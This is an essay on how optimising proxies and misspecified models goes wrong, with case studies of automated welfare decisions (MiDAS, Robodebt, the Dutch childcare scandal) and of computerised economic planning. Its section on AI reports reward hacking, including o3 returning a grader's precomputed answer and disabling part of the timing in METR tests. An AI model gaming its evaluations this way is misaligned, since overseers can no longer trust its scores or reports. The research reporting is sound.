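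Modellers were hearing the same complaints. In *On Complaints About Applying Models Effectively*, William Orchard-Hays, who had written some of the earliest linear programming software, counted at least six expressions of dissatisfaction within two or three months. These included federal surveys in which officials said they could not make proper use of large models they had paid for.

Most of these criticisms don't apply to RAND's fire models in New York. The models were small and cheap, they addressed a specific problem, as Lee recommended, and a fire chief could understand the square-root law from a single page. But they were still misspecified, because they left out any effect of closures on the number of fires. Miller warns about this kind of missing feedback in partial models.

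The physicist Leo Kadanoff, whose criticism of large simulations began with *Urban Dynamics*, calls partially calibrated models "a form of argumentation" in *Innovations in Statistical Physics* (2014). On that view, a fire-company model should be treated like a lawyer's brief, and people who would lose a firehouse should have the chance to answer it.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Lee, Hoos and Brewer criticised models that officials could hardly use. In 1975 and 1976, a Bank of England economist, an American psychologist and an American economist each described what goes wrong when officials do use a model or measure.

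Charles Goodhart's claim came from a failure in British monetary policy. Past figures showed a stable relationship between money, incomes and interest rates, so the Bank of England expected to control the money supply by changing interest rates. After a 1971 reform freed banks to compete for deposits, the money supply grew much faster than the relationship implied. Goodhart remarked in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the more familiar paraphrase, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

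The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a company in Texarkana, USA, that was paid according to pupils' test scores. The company taught pupils the answers to questions from the test, which made the scores misleading and took up time the pupils could have spent learning something else.

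Robert Lucas's critique, also from 1976, is that models fitted to past behaviour can fail when policy changes, because people respond to the new policy. Suppose households spend 90 per cent of any rise in income that they expect to last, and 20 per cent of one they expect to be temporary. If they expected nine-tenths of past rises to last, the data show them spending 83 per cent of extra income. A government using this figure would expect a single payment of $1,000 to each household to raise its spending by $830. But households know the payment is temporary, so they spend only $200. The 83 per cent figure was accurate, but it depended on the policy in place when economists measured it.

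People often call all three claims Goodhart's law, but the problems they describe need different remedies. An honest inspector could have caught the company in Texarkana, but inspection would not have helped with the British banks, which were competing legally for business, or the households, which were acting sensibly. Lucas's remedy was to model people's reasons for acting, so that economists could work out how a new policy would change their behaviour. This is good advice if the theory of those reasons is right, but a wrong theory leaves the model misspecified in a different place.

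### Why the best score disappoints

Random error can cause trouble even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a city scores possible sites for a clinic, and each score is the site's true value plus an error:

*S* = *V* + *E*.

*V* and *E* are independent, and both follow a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution with the same variance. The city chooses the site with the highest score, 40 points above the average. Since *V* and *E* vary in exactly the same way, the total gives no clue about which of them contributed more, so on average each contributed half. The city should expect the site to be 20 points better than average. More generally,

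expected true advantage = apparent advantage × var(*V*) ÷ (var(*V*) + var(*E*)).

The next table shows what happens as the city examines more sites, if *V* and *E* each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The last column adds a rare blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that raises one score in a thousand by several hundred points.

| Sites examined | Apparent advantage of the winner | True advantage | True advantage with rare blunders |
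|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 35 | 18 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 | 10 |

With ordinary errors, a wider search finds a better site, although that site falls further short of its score. But if some scores contain blunders, searching 1,000 sites gives a slightly worse result than searching ten, because a list of 1,000 probably contains a blunder and the site with the blunder is always chosen. A more powerful optimiser can therefore make things worse even when nobody cheats, but only if large errors are common enough among the highest scores.

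### What the objective leaves out

An objective function that omits something people value causes a different problem, because the optimiser can score higher by sacrificing whatever is missing. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

In their setting, people value *L* attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The objective function rises with *J* of these attributes and ignores the rest. Every attribute has a minimum, and all of them draw on limited resources, so reducing one frees resources for another. Their theorem is that if the optimiser's successive choices settle on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. This would raise the objective function,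 so the state could not have been final.

Suppose a housing department has 100 staff hours a week and spends *a* hours on emergency repairs and *b* on preventive maintenance. The true value of its work is √*a* + √*b*, but the council rewards only emergency repairs. As the department moves hours into repairs, the true value rises from 13.4 at 20 hours of repairs to 14.1 at 50, then falls to 13.4 at 80 and 10 at 100. The department's score rises throughout. A council that checked the results early would see a real improvement and might increase the reward.

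The size of the loss depends on how low the ignored attribute can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further conditions, if that minimum is low enough, optimisation can push the true value below any given level. Their result would not apply if prompt repairs also kept the roofs sound, because rewarding repairs would then improve both. The theorem also assumes that the optimiser can move resources freely and keeps going until it can gain nothing more. A Soviet manager choosing products by weight came fairly close to this, but New York's analysts did not, because they were comparing a limited number of closures.

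### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A planner whose objective included every valued attribute would still depend on forecasts, which can change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Three later scholars replied that a forecast can still come true if it allows for its own effect. Such a forecast exists as long as small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in the outcome.

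Suppose, for example, that when a city forecasts a delay of *f* minutes on a bridge, some drivers stay away and the actual delay is 45 − 0.5*f*. A forecast of 40 minutes leads to a delay of 25, but a forecast of 30 is correct. If the city uses each day's delay as the next day's forecast, the forecasts run 40, 25, 32.5, 28.75 and approach 30. If drivers react three times as strongly, so that the delay is 75 − 1.5*f*, a forecast of 30 is still correct. But a city that starts at 32 gets 27, then 34.5, then 23.25, and the errors keep growing.

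Machine-learning researchers call this effect performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a change in the data caused by using a predictive model, and treats it as more than a new name for Goodhart's law. Nobody in the traffic example is trying to hit a target or deceive the city. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the similar example of the property website Zillow, whose price predictions affect sale prices. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the cycle that follows when developers retrain a model on data it has already influenced. The bus planner who cut a route, counted fewer passengers and cut it again was in the same cycle.

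Optimising a model for accuracy can still lead to bad outcomes. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions affect the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, if a city forecasts that a neighbourhood will decline, lenders may refuse mortgages there and cause the decline. If the city forecasts a recovery instead, lenders may return and the neighbourhood will recover. Either forecast would be accurate, so the city could not use accuracy to choose which one to publish.

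### Over-optimised rewards in AI

AI training lets researchers observe over-optimisation in controlled experiments. To train a language model on human preferences, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for human preferences, and the optimiser can try far more options than any factory manager could.

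Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested this in a 2023 study. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against an imitation, the score it got from the imitation kept rising, while its score from the large model rose and then fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, now treats this as a standard hazard. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) summarises the study as finding that a bigger imitation delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

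*Reward Under Attack* also reports a newer experiment with reward models that score each step of a model's reasoning. Training drove these scores almost to the maximum, but the share of correct final answers stagnated. Part of the gain came from changes in style. A reward model can therefore closely match human choices on ordinary answers and still fail once a language model has learned to produce unusual ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as a case of making decisions with a misspecified model.

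AI agents can also interfere with the measurement. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked to write a faster program, OpenAI's o3 found the correct answer that the grading software had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. METR found reward hacking in about 30 per cent of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1 per cent of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. The company in Texarkana had a similar advantage because it knew the questions.

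These results are strong evidence that a system can score highly without achieving the goal, but they do not show that optimising a proxy is useless. In the experiments by Gao and his colleagues, the language model improved at first, and the difficulty was knowing when to stop optimising.

### Remedies and when they fail

The most obvious remedy is to use several measures. In the clinic example, averaging four scores with independent errors cuts the error's share of the winner's advantage from a half to a fifth. Averaging helps much less if all four scores rely on the same outdated census. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that using several reward models together reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models made similar mistakes. Someone must also set the weights in a combined score, which means writing a new objective function.

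Another approach is to optimise less. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed that an optimiser could choose at random from, say, the top tenth of options instead of taking the best. With 1,000 clinic sites and rare blunders, this gives an expected advantage of about 12 points, compared with 10 for choosing the highest-scoring site. But without blunders, it gives up nearly half of the 23 points the city could have had. The right cutoff depends on how bad the errors are, which is usually unknown. A council would also have trouble defending a lottery for clinic sites.

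AI developers usually limit optimisation by penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting version. They can also penalise answers for which the reward estimate is unreliable. A city could similarly discount scores based on poor data. If a site scores 25 points above average, but only half of such an advantage is usually real, the city would count the advantage as 12.5 points. A site that scores 20 points above average, with four-fifths of the advantage usually real, would count as 16 and be the better choice. The city can only discount data it already suspects is unreliable.

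Audits can catch what a formula misses if the auditors look in the right place. If one of a thousand scores is a blunder, checking 50 at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, while checking the ten highest would almost certainly find it. The *Deep Reinforcement Learning* textbook recommends testing a finished model against human judgements not used in its training, just as an exam tests students on questions they haven't seen. Audits fail when the auditors are corrupt, as in the Uzbek cotton fraud, and are less useful when the real outcome is rare, as fire deaths are.

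Officials can also revise the goal as they learn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting people update the objective can lead to better results, but the updates have to keep pace with the changes being made. If the housing department moves ten hours a year into emergency repairs, the council has time to notice neglected roofs and start rewarding maintenance, but if the department moves all its hours at once, the damage may come before the next review. Frequent revision also gives managers the same incentive Soviet managers had to hide capacity, and it creates more openings for political capture.

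### Human judgement as the alternative

A government that gave up formal models would still rely on proxies. A mayor without a model may judge fire protection by the number of complaints, which favours residents who know how to complain, and nobody can inspect how much weight the mayor gives each consideration. Miller argues that without a tested model, debates about transport investment often turn into "ideological, ill-informed political squabbles".

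Good evidence supports part of this reply. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies.

The arithmetic of selection also applies when people choose. Suppose the mayor picks whichever of ten clinic sites seems best, and the errors in those impressions have three times the variance of the sites' true values. The expected advantage is about 8 points, less than the 10 points from searching 1,000 sites with a formula that sometimes makes very large errors.

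However, Grove and his colleagues compared predictions, and most of the people in those studies had no reason to manipulate the formula, so their results are weak evidence of what happens once a formula distributes money and everyone knows how it works. Different officials also make different mistakes, whereas a single formula can repeat the same one in every district. People can also notice when an answer is absurd. A mayor who saw a clinic site with a score of 500 would probably ask somebody to check the figures.

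## Automated decisions in welfare and schools, 2013–2025

New York's fire chiefs could reject a model's recommendations. Michigan removed that kind of check in October 2013, when its unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide which claimants had committed fraud. The state could then accuse someone of fraud, set the penalty and start collecting it before any official had read the file.

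Employers reported each worker's pay by quarter, while claimants reported their earnings by week. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of how the software turned mismatches between the two into fraud findings. It spread the quarter's pay evenly over its weeks, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings in March seemed to be hiding income. The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software recorded fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, so a $1,000 discrepancy could become a $5,000 debt before interest.

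Michigan's MiDAS software flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state had by then reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone, and 93 per cent of those findings were wrong. Government Technology reports that the agency admitted falsely accusing about 20,000 people, and that some 28,000 other findings, in which staff had some part, had a lower but still significant error rate. Human involvement seems to have helped, though not enough to make the accusations reliable.

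The agency had reason to look for money because it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after a recession in which Michigan's unemployment rate passed 15 per cent (University of Michigan, 2024). It also faced real fraud, and paid billions of dollars to fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. An agency can accuse innocent people while missing guilty ones, and counting its fraud findings doesn't show how often it does either.

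### How Robodebt created debts

Australia made almost the same error on a larger scale. Its welfare department had compared recipients' reported earnings with tax records for years. This produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), a report by Richard Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the automated system that replaced this process. The department planned 783,000 reviews under the new system in 2016–17. It expected to save work by sending letters automatically, moving much of the calculation online and no longer asking employers for pay records. Recipients now had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, and if they did not, the software filled the gaps with their average income.

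Suppose a single person earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses the job and claims unemployment benefit for the remaining 13.

| Per fortnight | First half, working | Second half, on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$538.80 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$16.20 |

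The rates come from YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September*, which covers the benefit as it stood in late 2017. A recipient could earn A$104 a fortnight without losing anything, then lost 50 cents of each dollar up to A$254 and 60 cents of each dollar above that. On earnings of A$1,000, the reduction is

0.5 × (254 − 104) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 254) = A$522.60.

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$6,793.80. The whole debt is false because the person reported all their income correctly. At first, the software could also automatically add a 10 per cent recovery fee if the person did not reply.

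The example assumes that the employer listed the job as lasting all year. With the correct dates, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each working fortnight and nothing to the rest, and there would be no debt. But correct dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week. The rule was misspecified because it assumed steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, found that almost no recipients with earnings had a completely stable income.

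Averaging could also err in the recipient's favour. Someone on benefits all year who earned A$400 one fortnight and nothing the next should have lost A$162.60 in benefits every four weeks. Averaging treated their earnings as A$200 a fortnight, which reduced their benefits by only A$96 over the same period. Glenn found errors in both directions, but only overstated debts led to demands for money that people did not owe.

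Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia's summary of a class action. Some people went without food, and several families have linked a relative's suicide to a demand for payment.

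### What officials knew

The scheme lasted more than four years despite early legal warnings. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Jonathan Beach, 2026), a later judgment in the same case, quotes a royal commission's history of the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, the minister, Scott Morrison, received a warning that the plan would need new legislation. A few weeks later, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary, did not mention averaging, and promised A$1.7 billion in savings from the wider package over five years. The commission concluded that Morrison, by failing to ask why the advice had changed, had allowed Cabinet to be misled.

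In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC 2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the other department while it prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's inquiry in 2017. The commission cleared four other people. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, it referred nobody for prosecution because the admissible evidence would not have proved an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

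The Ombudsman's inquiry was the best early chance to stop the scheme. Glenn criticised its confusing letters and hidden telephone number, but he accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. The department could then cite his report in its defence. An audit that checks only whether software follows its rules will pass a system whose rules are unlawful. Glenn's inquiry also relied on officials who were hiding the legal problem.

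This was political capture similar to that in Soviet ministries, with officials who had a stake in the outcome controlling what the reviewers could see. Ministers also had a political interest in looking tough on "welfare cheats". But both motives would have done less harm if the department had still needed to collect payslips before sending a bill.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Most of the damage in the Dutch scandal came from a harsh legal rule and the way officials applied it. People often blame the scandal on a racist algorithm. The algorithm was discriminatory, but it did not set anyone's debt.

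The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked them afterwards. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff could not see why an application had scored highly. The model also took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Other families came under suspicion without the model, because a special team was investigating whole childminding agencies. In one case the tax authority stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same agency.

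The size of the debt depended on how officials and judges read the law. For example, a family's childcare might cost €12,000 a year, with the state paying €10,000 and the parents owing €2,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,500, a proportionate rule would have based the benefit on the €11,500 actually spent and required them to repay about €417. The tax authority instead reclaimed all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019 and later admitted that it should have abandoned it sooner.

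Officials made matters worse by labelling many parents as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which kept them from getting an affordable repayment plan, and by leaving documents out of files that parents needed for their appeals. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in the case of the childminding agency and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on it. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

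Removing nationality from the model would have spread investigations more fairly, but a Dutch family with a missing receipt would still have owed €10,000. A proportionate repayment rule was the more important reform because it would have protected families no matter why they were investigated.

### Appeals and compensation

In all three countries, people could formally object.

| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
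|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Appeal against the fraud finding | Internal review, then a tribunal | Objection to the tax authority, then the courts |
| Main obstacle | Many people never saw the notice | Rulings changed one debt and left the rule in place | The highest court supported the rule |
| Practice ended | August 2015 | November 2019 | October 2019 |
| Compensation | 2024 | After settlements in 2021 and 2026 | Mostly from 2021 |

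Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a welfare debt. The department corrected or cancelled the debts in those cases but continued to average everyone else's income. The rulings were accurate feedback, but they did not reach the people who could change the formula. The tribunal did not publish its first-level welfare decisions, so other recipients could not cite them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important decisions. It also asked the government to let outside experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and to consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

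Courts were slow to provide compensation, and each settlement had limits. A Michigan lawsuit from 2015 led to a final $20 million settlement in January 2024. The lawyers said class members would get back more than they had lost, but only about 3,000 people qualified because the state's Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that many had sued too late. MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) quotes the judge who approved the settlement as calling it "100 percent" or better for those the lawyers could represent, "given the limitations" set by that ruling.

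Australia promised refunds in 2020 and paid a further A$112 million after the 2021 settlement, or about A$260 each for 394,000 people after legal costs. The judge in 2021 saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The royal commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the lawyers had not seen. Two victims applied to reopen the case, and in June 2026 Justice Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation.

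People who had money taken from them can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving loss, or submit evidence and wait for an individual assessment. The court expects the last payments in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. People whose debts did not depend on averaging, because they supplied payslips after a Robodebt letter, get nothing. Unlike the first settlement, the new one requires people to register. One objector pointed out that the poorest victims were the least likely to know this. About 125,000 people registered.

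SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. This is almost exactly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it appears to be money the government never had a right to claim. But the settlements alone come to A$660 million, and the savings used to justify the scheme did not exist.

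### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal and tried to build a welfare-fraud model without the same faults. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project, called Smart Check. The model scored new welfare applications and flagged the ones that might deserve an investigation, but a caseworker would make the decision. Because the check came before any money was paid, a mistake could delay a benefit but not create years of debt.

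The city chose a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score. It used 15 factors, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. Even without these, the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others in tests, because the remaining factors carried some of the same information. The past investigations used to train it may also have been biased, since caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. The developers gave some past cases more weight and others less, and the measured bias largely disappeared.

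The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. The aim had been to investigate fewer people, but the model flagged more than the existing process did, and it was little better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. Bias also returned, but the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women.

Some of this reversal could be due to chance. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20 per cent of both honest men and honest women. In a pilot with 100 honest men and 100 honest women, the error rates for the two groups will differ by at least eight percentage points almost one time in five. A longer pilot would have separated chance from bias, but it would also have exposed more applicants to a model that had shown no clear benefit.

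Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed it from early on. Its members objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, and correcting the model for bias could not address that objection. The pilot is evidence that a careful team can remove bias from its test data and still find it among new applicants, though one city's results cannot show that a fair fraud model is impossible. The city found this bias within months because it had decided in advance what would count as success and had compared the model with its own caseworkers. Australia also ran pilots, in 2015, but then expanded a scheme whose central assumption was false.

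### Boston's buses and bell times

In 2017 Boston's public schools held a competition to improve a bus system that cost more than $100 million a year, and a team from MIT won. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin describe the work in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019). The district adopted the team's routes, which needed 50 fewer buses and saved $5 million a year without lowering the standard of service. The designers made this evaluation themselves, but a smaller fleet is easy to verify.

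The team then turned to school start times. If three schools each need ten buses and all start at 8.30, the city needs 30 buses, but the same ten may be able to serve all three if the schools start an hour apart. Some pupils must then start early. In Boston these had often been teenagers, although medical research suggests that early starts deprive them of sleep. The school committee unanimously approved a policy that favoured later starts for high schools and earlier finishes for young children, and the optimiser searched for a timetable to fit it.

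Under the timetable announced on 7 December 2017, the share of high-school pupils starting after 8.00 would have risen from 27 to 94 per cent. About 85 per cent of schools would have changed their hours, and many elementary schools would have started at 7.15 or 7.30. Parents who would have had to find afternoon childcare or change their working hours protested at once. The superintendent withdrew the plan on 22 December, before it took effect.

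The optimiser found a good solution to the problem the district had set, but the objective function was wrong because it gave too little weight to the disruption caused by changing start times. Large changes are disproportionately disruptive. A parent can usually adapt to a school that starts 15 minutes earlier, whereas a two-hour change may cause someone to lose their job. The planners lacked this information until the protest. The district could have limited how far any school's start time moved and accepted a more expensive timetable.

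It also worked as a veto, though not necessarily a fair one. A veto can stop a harmful plan, but it also preserves existing unfairness. Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, argued in *Wired* in 2018 that the old timetable had favoured whiter and wealthier schools, and that many of the protesters came from families it suited. The withdrawal of the new timetable left thousands of teenagers with early starts, and their parents may have had less time to attend meetings.

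Boston's parents had advantages that welfare recipients lacked. Everyone could read the proposed timetable before it took effect, and each school had parents who already knew one another. Robodebt recipients each got a letter with a debt already calculated, and they had no easy way to find out that thousands of others had received the same kind of letter.

### A success in New York's schools

Inquiries and lawsuits are a poor sample of automated decisions because they usually begin after something has gone wrong. They can show how a system failed, but not how often such systems fail. Better evidence would come from evaluations planned before the results were known, but these are scarce.

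One of the best examples is New York's high school admissions. Until 2003, schools made offers separately, so some pupils had several while about a third of applicants had none after the main round. Officials then placed those pupils, often in schools they had not requested. The city replaced this process with an algorithm called deferred acceptance. Pupils rank schools and apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone with lower priority. The process repeats until no rejected pupil has a school left to try.

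A pupil who can list enough schools gains nothing by misstating a preference. Asking for a popular school first does not reduce the chance of getting the second choice, because schools do not finalize any places until the matching ends. New York's pupils could therefore safely report their true preferences, unlike Soviet managers and Michigan claimants, who had reason to fear that an honest report would hurt them.

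In *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (2017), Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak estimated that the new system achieved 80 per cent of the possible improvement over sending every child to a neighbourhood school. The pupils who would probably have gone without an offer under the old system gained most, including in their later achievement at school. Two of the three had helped to design the new system. Their estimate of its benefits depends on inferring how much pupils valued each school from how they ranked them, but the fall in the number of pupils without an offer does not.

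This algorithm had more authority than Smart Check and did more good. It assigned a fixed number of seats using families' stated preferences, and it replaced a process that was visibly failing. It could not create more places at good schools, and the city still decides which pupils each school must prioritize.

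## Can modern computing plan an economy better?

New York's school-matching algorithm only allocates existing places, whereas an economic planner must also decide what to make, how to make it and where to send it. Soviet planners had few computers and Cybersyn's team could use only one at a time, so some advocates of planning think these projects came too early.

That can't be the whole explanation. The Politburo rejected OGAS partly because of who would control it, and no computer could have made up for false reports of cotton production. But politics may have blocked something that was technically possible then or has become so since. If so, a willing government with modern computers might succeed where the earlier ones failed.

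### The case for trying again

Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, made the best-known case for planning an economy by computer in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They proposed planning in physical units and hours of labour, using the same rounds of correction that Soviet clerks did by hand. Computers can repeat these rounds quickly because most products need only a few others directly. In an economy with 10 million products, each made from 100 others, one round needs a billion multiplications, and 20 rounds are enough for an accurate answer if each halves the remaining error. A modern desktop computer with enough memory can do all 20 in under a minute. The textbook method of eliminating one unknown at a time could take over 300 billion billion steps.

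Cockshott and Cottrell also explained how planners would learn what people want. Workers would earn credits for the hours they worked and spend them in shops, which would adjust prices until the stock sold. If a coat took ten hours to make, planners would order more coats if it sold out at fifteen credits and fewer if it sold only at five. This is Lange's feedback loop, limited to consumer goods. The scheme doesn't answer Mises's objection that counting hours of labour leaves out scarce materials.

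*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) has the more modest aim of supplying basic goods directly to citizens and leaving the rest to markets. Each day, factories would report how their needs vary with output, and citizens would report what they expect to use. A computer would revise the plan every night and score it by its worst shortfall. If one group received 95 per cent of its promised food but only 60 per cent of its electricity, the score could be no higher than 0.6, and extra food would not raise it. But if the electricity shortage could not be fixed, no other improvement would raise the score either, so the planner would have no reason to make one.

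Samothrakis used imaginary data to solve the basic equations for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods in under 20 seconds on a desktop computer. A second simulation modelled a village with three products. The village grew steadily by investing part of its output, but when some of its stock vanished at random, low investment led to a permanent collapse.

Samothrakis accepts that Hayek's argument about knowledge still holds, but thinks it matters much less for food, shelter and electricity, because people's basic needs are similar and change slowly. That is a good reason to start with these goods. The proposal's weakest assumption is that everyone in the plan has an interest in cooperating, which was not true of Soviet managers.

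### Finding the best plan

Finding the best plan takes a much larger calculation than balancing supplies. Cosma Shalizi, the statistician who criticised Cybersyn's software, estimated how large in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet mathematicians.

For a linear programme with *n* quantities to choose, *m* constraints and a tolerated error of *ε*, the best guarantee Shalizi cited was a number of steps proportional to

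(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*).

If *m* grows in proportion to *n*, a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times longer. The Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan for 12 million quantities in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation would take about a thousand years.

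Accepting a rougher answer hardly helps, because by the formula, allowing an error of one in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the computing time. Kantorovich's followers wanted to calculate just the prices and let factories do the rest, but Shalizi knew of no way to do this that was easier than calculating the full plan.

The thousand-year estimate is now out of date. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that the running time of a different method grows roughly as *n*^2.37. With the same starting point of one second, this method would take about five months instead of a thousand years, although their result is a theorem and not software for planning a country. With a million locations instead of a thousand, even this method would take more than a million years. These formulas describe the worst case, and a real economy might take less time.

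Planners could split the problem into parts and ignore some of the links between them. Shalizi observes that each part would then resemble a firm, and the mismatches between parts would resemble what socialists call "the anarchy of the market". He cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people who trade in pairs can come close to a set of equilibrium prices in time that grows only as *n*². But the outcome depends on the order in which they trade, so it may be a poor one.

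In a reply to his critics, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi stressed that planning is entirely possible with good data, a clear objective and a problem of limited scope. The scope that can be planned grows with computing power. He and the defenders of planning disagree less on this point than they seem to, since planning Samothrakis's basic goods is a much smaller problem than planning 12 billion local ones.

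### What speed leaves unsolved

Linear programming assumes that doubling output doubles its cost. Many real activities have a fixed cost, such as the crew and fuel that a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs even when it is almost empty. Mathematicians call such problems non-convex, because a mixture of two workable plans may not be workable. Suppose planners must decide whether to build each of 40 factories. There are about a trillion combinations, and every ten extra factories multiply that number by about a thousand. If the planners checked every combination, a computer a thousand times faster would let them consider only ten more factories. Practical software rules out most combinations without checking them and often finds good plans, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. Fixed costs are also a problem for markets, because they tend to produce monopolies.

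Planners also need an objective function to maximise. Kantorovich avoided weighing every product against every other by maximising output in fixed proportions, say three nappies for every towel, though somebody still had to choose the proportions. Citizens could vote on broad alternatives, such as more housing or more cars, but officials would then have to fill in millions of details. Shalizi points out that these details also involve choices about whose wishes matter.

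Defenders of planning often point to Walmart, which coordinates an enormous supply chain without an internal market. Shalizi answers that a company can plan because profit gives it an objective that is "both unambiguous and blinkered". A government can't use profit in the same way, because it would be setting the prices that determine the profit. But the market's objective is also a problem, because it weights people's wishes by how much money they have, which Shalizi finds repulsive when some people are very poor.

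| Obstacle | Effect of faster computers |
|---|---|
| Balancing supplies when needs and recipes are known | Largely removed already |
| Choosing the best plan when costs are proportional | Reduced, but large problems remain out of reach |
| Fixed costs and all-or-nothing projects | Reduced for particular cases, with no general guarantee |
| False reports | Contradictions are easier to find, but consistent lies survive |
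| Disagreement about what goods are worth | None, though people can see the consequences of each choice sooner |

Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners. That is slightly too pessimistic, since New York's school-matching algorithm let pupils rank schools honestly without hurting their chances. Managers are a harder case when good results lead planners to raise their targets.

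### AI and the man on the spot

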